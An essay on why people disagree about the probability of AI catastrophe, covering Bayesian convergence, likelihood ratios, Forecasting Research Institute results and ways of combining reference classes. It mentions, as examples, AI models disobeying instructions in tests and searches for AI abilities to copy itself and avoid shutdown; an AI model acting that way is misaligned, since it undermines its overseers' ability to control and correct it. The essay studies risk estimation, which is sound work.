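Some disagreements about AI disappear with data. Suppose two people want to know how often an AI model disobeys instructions in a certain test. One follows Laplace and starts with one imaginary case of disobedience and one of obedience, which gives a credence of 1/2 that the model will disobey next time. The other starts with one imaginary case of disobedience and 99 of obedience, which gives a credence of 1/100. If the model disobeys in 3 of the first 10 tests, their credences become 33% and 3.6%. If it disobeys in 300 of 10,000, their credences become 3.01% and 2.98%.

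*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces the general idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who held in 1954 that people will eventually learn the truth if they give it any probability above zero and their observations are informative. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who agree on which events have zero probability will eventually make the same predictions about future observations.

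The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions a common worry about convergence theorems, that the long run might be too long. For AI catastrophe there may be no long run, because it can happen at most once, and if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to update their probabilities. Before any catastrophe, people have to rely on indirect signs, such as how AI systems behave in tests, and they disagree about what those signs mean.

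Suppose the two people agree on the 3% rate of disobedience and both started with a 20% credence in catastrophe. One thinks that rate is five times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and moves to 56%. The other thinks it is half as probable, because visible disobedience warns developers in time, and moves to 11%. Another million tests would measure the rate more exactly but would not narrow the gap between them. When people are unsure how to interpret a rate, even an endless series of tests has only a limited likelihood ratio.

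Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a tiny amount of this uncertainty can be enough to prevent agreement. Each person can be nearly certain that they will eventually learn the truth and that the other won't. Their beliefs may be close for a long time, then move apart as they start to use finer details that they interpret differently. Whether this can happen depends on the kind of uncertainty. In a standard example, people still come to agree if the probability of very surprising rates falls exponentially or faster, as it does under a bell curve, but not if it falls much more slowly, as a power of their distance from the expected rate.

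People might be unsure even whether evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one example, nuclear residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site suggests a faulty instrument.

### One gold medal, two likelihood ratios

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

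Suppose Anna and Ben both had a 5% credence in AI catastrophe by 2100, and the medal surprised them both. Anna thinks catastrophe is likely mainly if AI advances too fast for safety research to keep up. She would have given the medal a 20% chance if catastrophe was coming and 5% if it wasn't, a ratio of 4, so her credence rises to 17%. Ben thinks powerful AI will arrive well before 2100 regardless, and that the danger depends on its goals. He would have given the medal a 6% chance if catastrophe was coming and 5% if it wasn't, a ratio of 1.2, so his credence rises to 5.9%. Someone who expects AI mathematicians to help solve safety problems might use a ratio below 1, which would lower their credence.

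Ben was slightly more surprised than Anna but changed his mind much less. How surprising an observation is doesn't determine its likelihood ratio, because it may be equally surprising whether or not catastrophe is coming.

How surprising a person finds the evidence limits how far it can move their probability. Someone who held both of the superforecasters' figures, 2.3% for the medal and 0.38% for extinction by AI by 2100, could raise their probability of extinction to at most 0.38/2.3, or 16.5%, on learning of the medal. They would reach 16.5% only if they had been certain that a future ending in extinction would include the medal.

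### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to look for evidence that would move both sides. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that over eight weeks the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't what had moved them. Going from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

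Participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

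An example with invented numbers shows why answering even a good question changes people's estimates so little. Suppose a worried person at 20% expects such a finding with 90% probability if catastrophe is coming and 70% if it isn't. The finding would raise their credence to 24%, and its absence would lower it to 8%. A sceptic at 0.12% might expect the finding with 80% probability if catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't. The ratio between the sceptic's two probabilities is much larger, but the finding would raise their credence only to about 1%.

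The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about research on making AI safe, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs that seek power in harmful ways.

In the earlier tournament, four months of discussion changed participants' forecasts little, which Karger and colleagues found puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. But unbiased people can also fail to converge if they interpret evidence differently. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it, which is a better sign of bias because a different reading of the evidence about AI doesn't explain it.

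### Should we split the difference?

The sceptics in the collaboration started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These starting points resemble Alexander's two reference classes, for which Laplace's rule gave 1/102 (inventions) and 13/14 (successor species). Someone who can't choose between the starting points could combine them.

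The plain average is (0.98% + 92.86%)/2, or about 47%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, the square root of their product. The odds are 1/101 and 13, so the result is √(13/101), or 0.36, which is a probability of about 26%.

The plain average assumes that one of the two sources is right and we have no idea which. That describes two rival reference classes quite well, though both could be wrong. The averaging has to be done before the evidence is applied. If we average first and then apply a ratio of 10, we get 90%. If we apply the ratio to each source and then average, we get 54%. The first answer is correct if one source is right, because the evidence was more likely if the species class was the right guide, so that class should now get more than half the weight.

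With the geometric mean, the order makes no difference, and the result is 78% either way. This method treats the sources as two opinions that deserve equal weight however the evidence turns out. It also gives extreme numbers much more influence than the plain average does. If the estimate from inventions had been one in a billion instead of 1/102, the plain average would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.01%.

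The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric method depends on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The method gives each event about 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to about 97.5%. We could scale them up so that they total 100%, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

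A commenter answered with a simulation in which experts look at the same developing evidence at different times. The experts who look last tend to give the more extreme forecasts, and the geometric method beats the plain average because it gives those forecasts more weight. The commenter also cited results from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the geometric method beat the plain average on yes-or-no questions. Neither result covers two reference classes that come from different histories and share no evidence.

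For AI, the plain average therefore seems easier to defend, but its equal weights apply indifference again, this time to reference classes. If we add a third class for the ten inventions that might have caused extinction, with a probability of 1/12, the average falls from 47% to 34%. Checking the fossils matters more here than choosing a formula. If successors caused only three of the twelve extinctions, the species class gives a probability of 4/14, and the original two classes then have an average of 15% and a geometric mean of 6%.

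### Who has been right about AI so far?

Another way to choose between starting points is to check whose forecasts have come true. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those were about results that AI has since achieved on the Olympiad and three standard tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
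| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But faster-than-expected improvement in language models largely explains all four, so the right ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

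Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. On AI, those formulas give different predictions, so a forecaster who wants to rely on the past still has to choose between assuming no change and extending the trend.

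The writer Benjamin Todd describes making that choice in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026.

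Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI researchers had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

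### Faster progress and the risk of catastrophe

People who underestimated AI progress may not have underestimated the danger. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives by then, times the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics' median probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 was already 90%, and the worried group's was 88%. If progress since then made a sceptic certain that it would arrive and changed nothing else, their probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. Consistent with this, the Forecasting Research Institute found that progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux of the disagreement between the groups.

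AI progress matters more to someone whose estimate is low because they expect slow change. The median sceptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median worried participant gave 2045. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. A sceptic who now thinks AI will take over that role this century should move some of that 30% into this century. Faster progress could also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the chance that AI causes severe harm if it takes over, as well as the chance that it takes over this century.

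Accuracy can't settle the matter directly either. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks.

### Showing how an estimate was made

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in debates about existential risk it is very hard to find people who state their starting belief. Anyone who gives a P(doom) could fix this by stating the partition, reference class and evidence behind it, then varying each in turn to show how the estimate changes.

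Suppose Anna divides the outcomes into catastrophe and no catastrophe. She compares AI with ten inventions that might have caused extinction but didn't, which gives her 1/12, and then applies her ratio of 4 for the Olympiad result. Her estimate is 27%. She could publish it with these alternatives:

| What changes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% |
| Partition: extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, with one imaginary case for each | 42% |
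| Reference class: a hundred major inventions | 4% |
| Reference class: twelve species, three of them wiped out by their successors | 62% |
| Evidence: Ben's ratio of 1.2 | 10% |

Her readers can now see that the choice of reference class matters most. They can also check whether she has counted any evidence twice. For example, if the Olympiad result persuaded her to compare AI with a more intelligent species, she can't also use it to multiply the odds. A reader who rejects her 1/12 can still apply her ratio of 4 to their own starting point.
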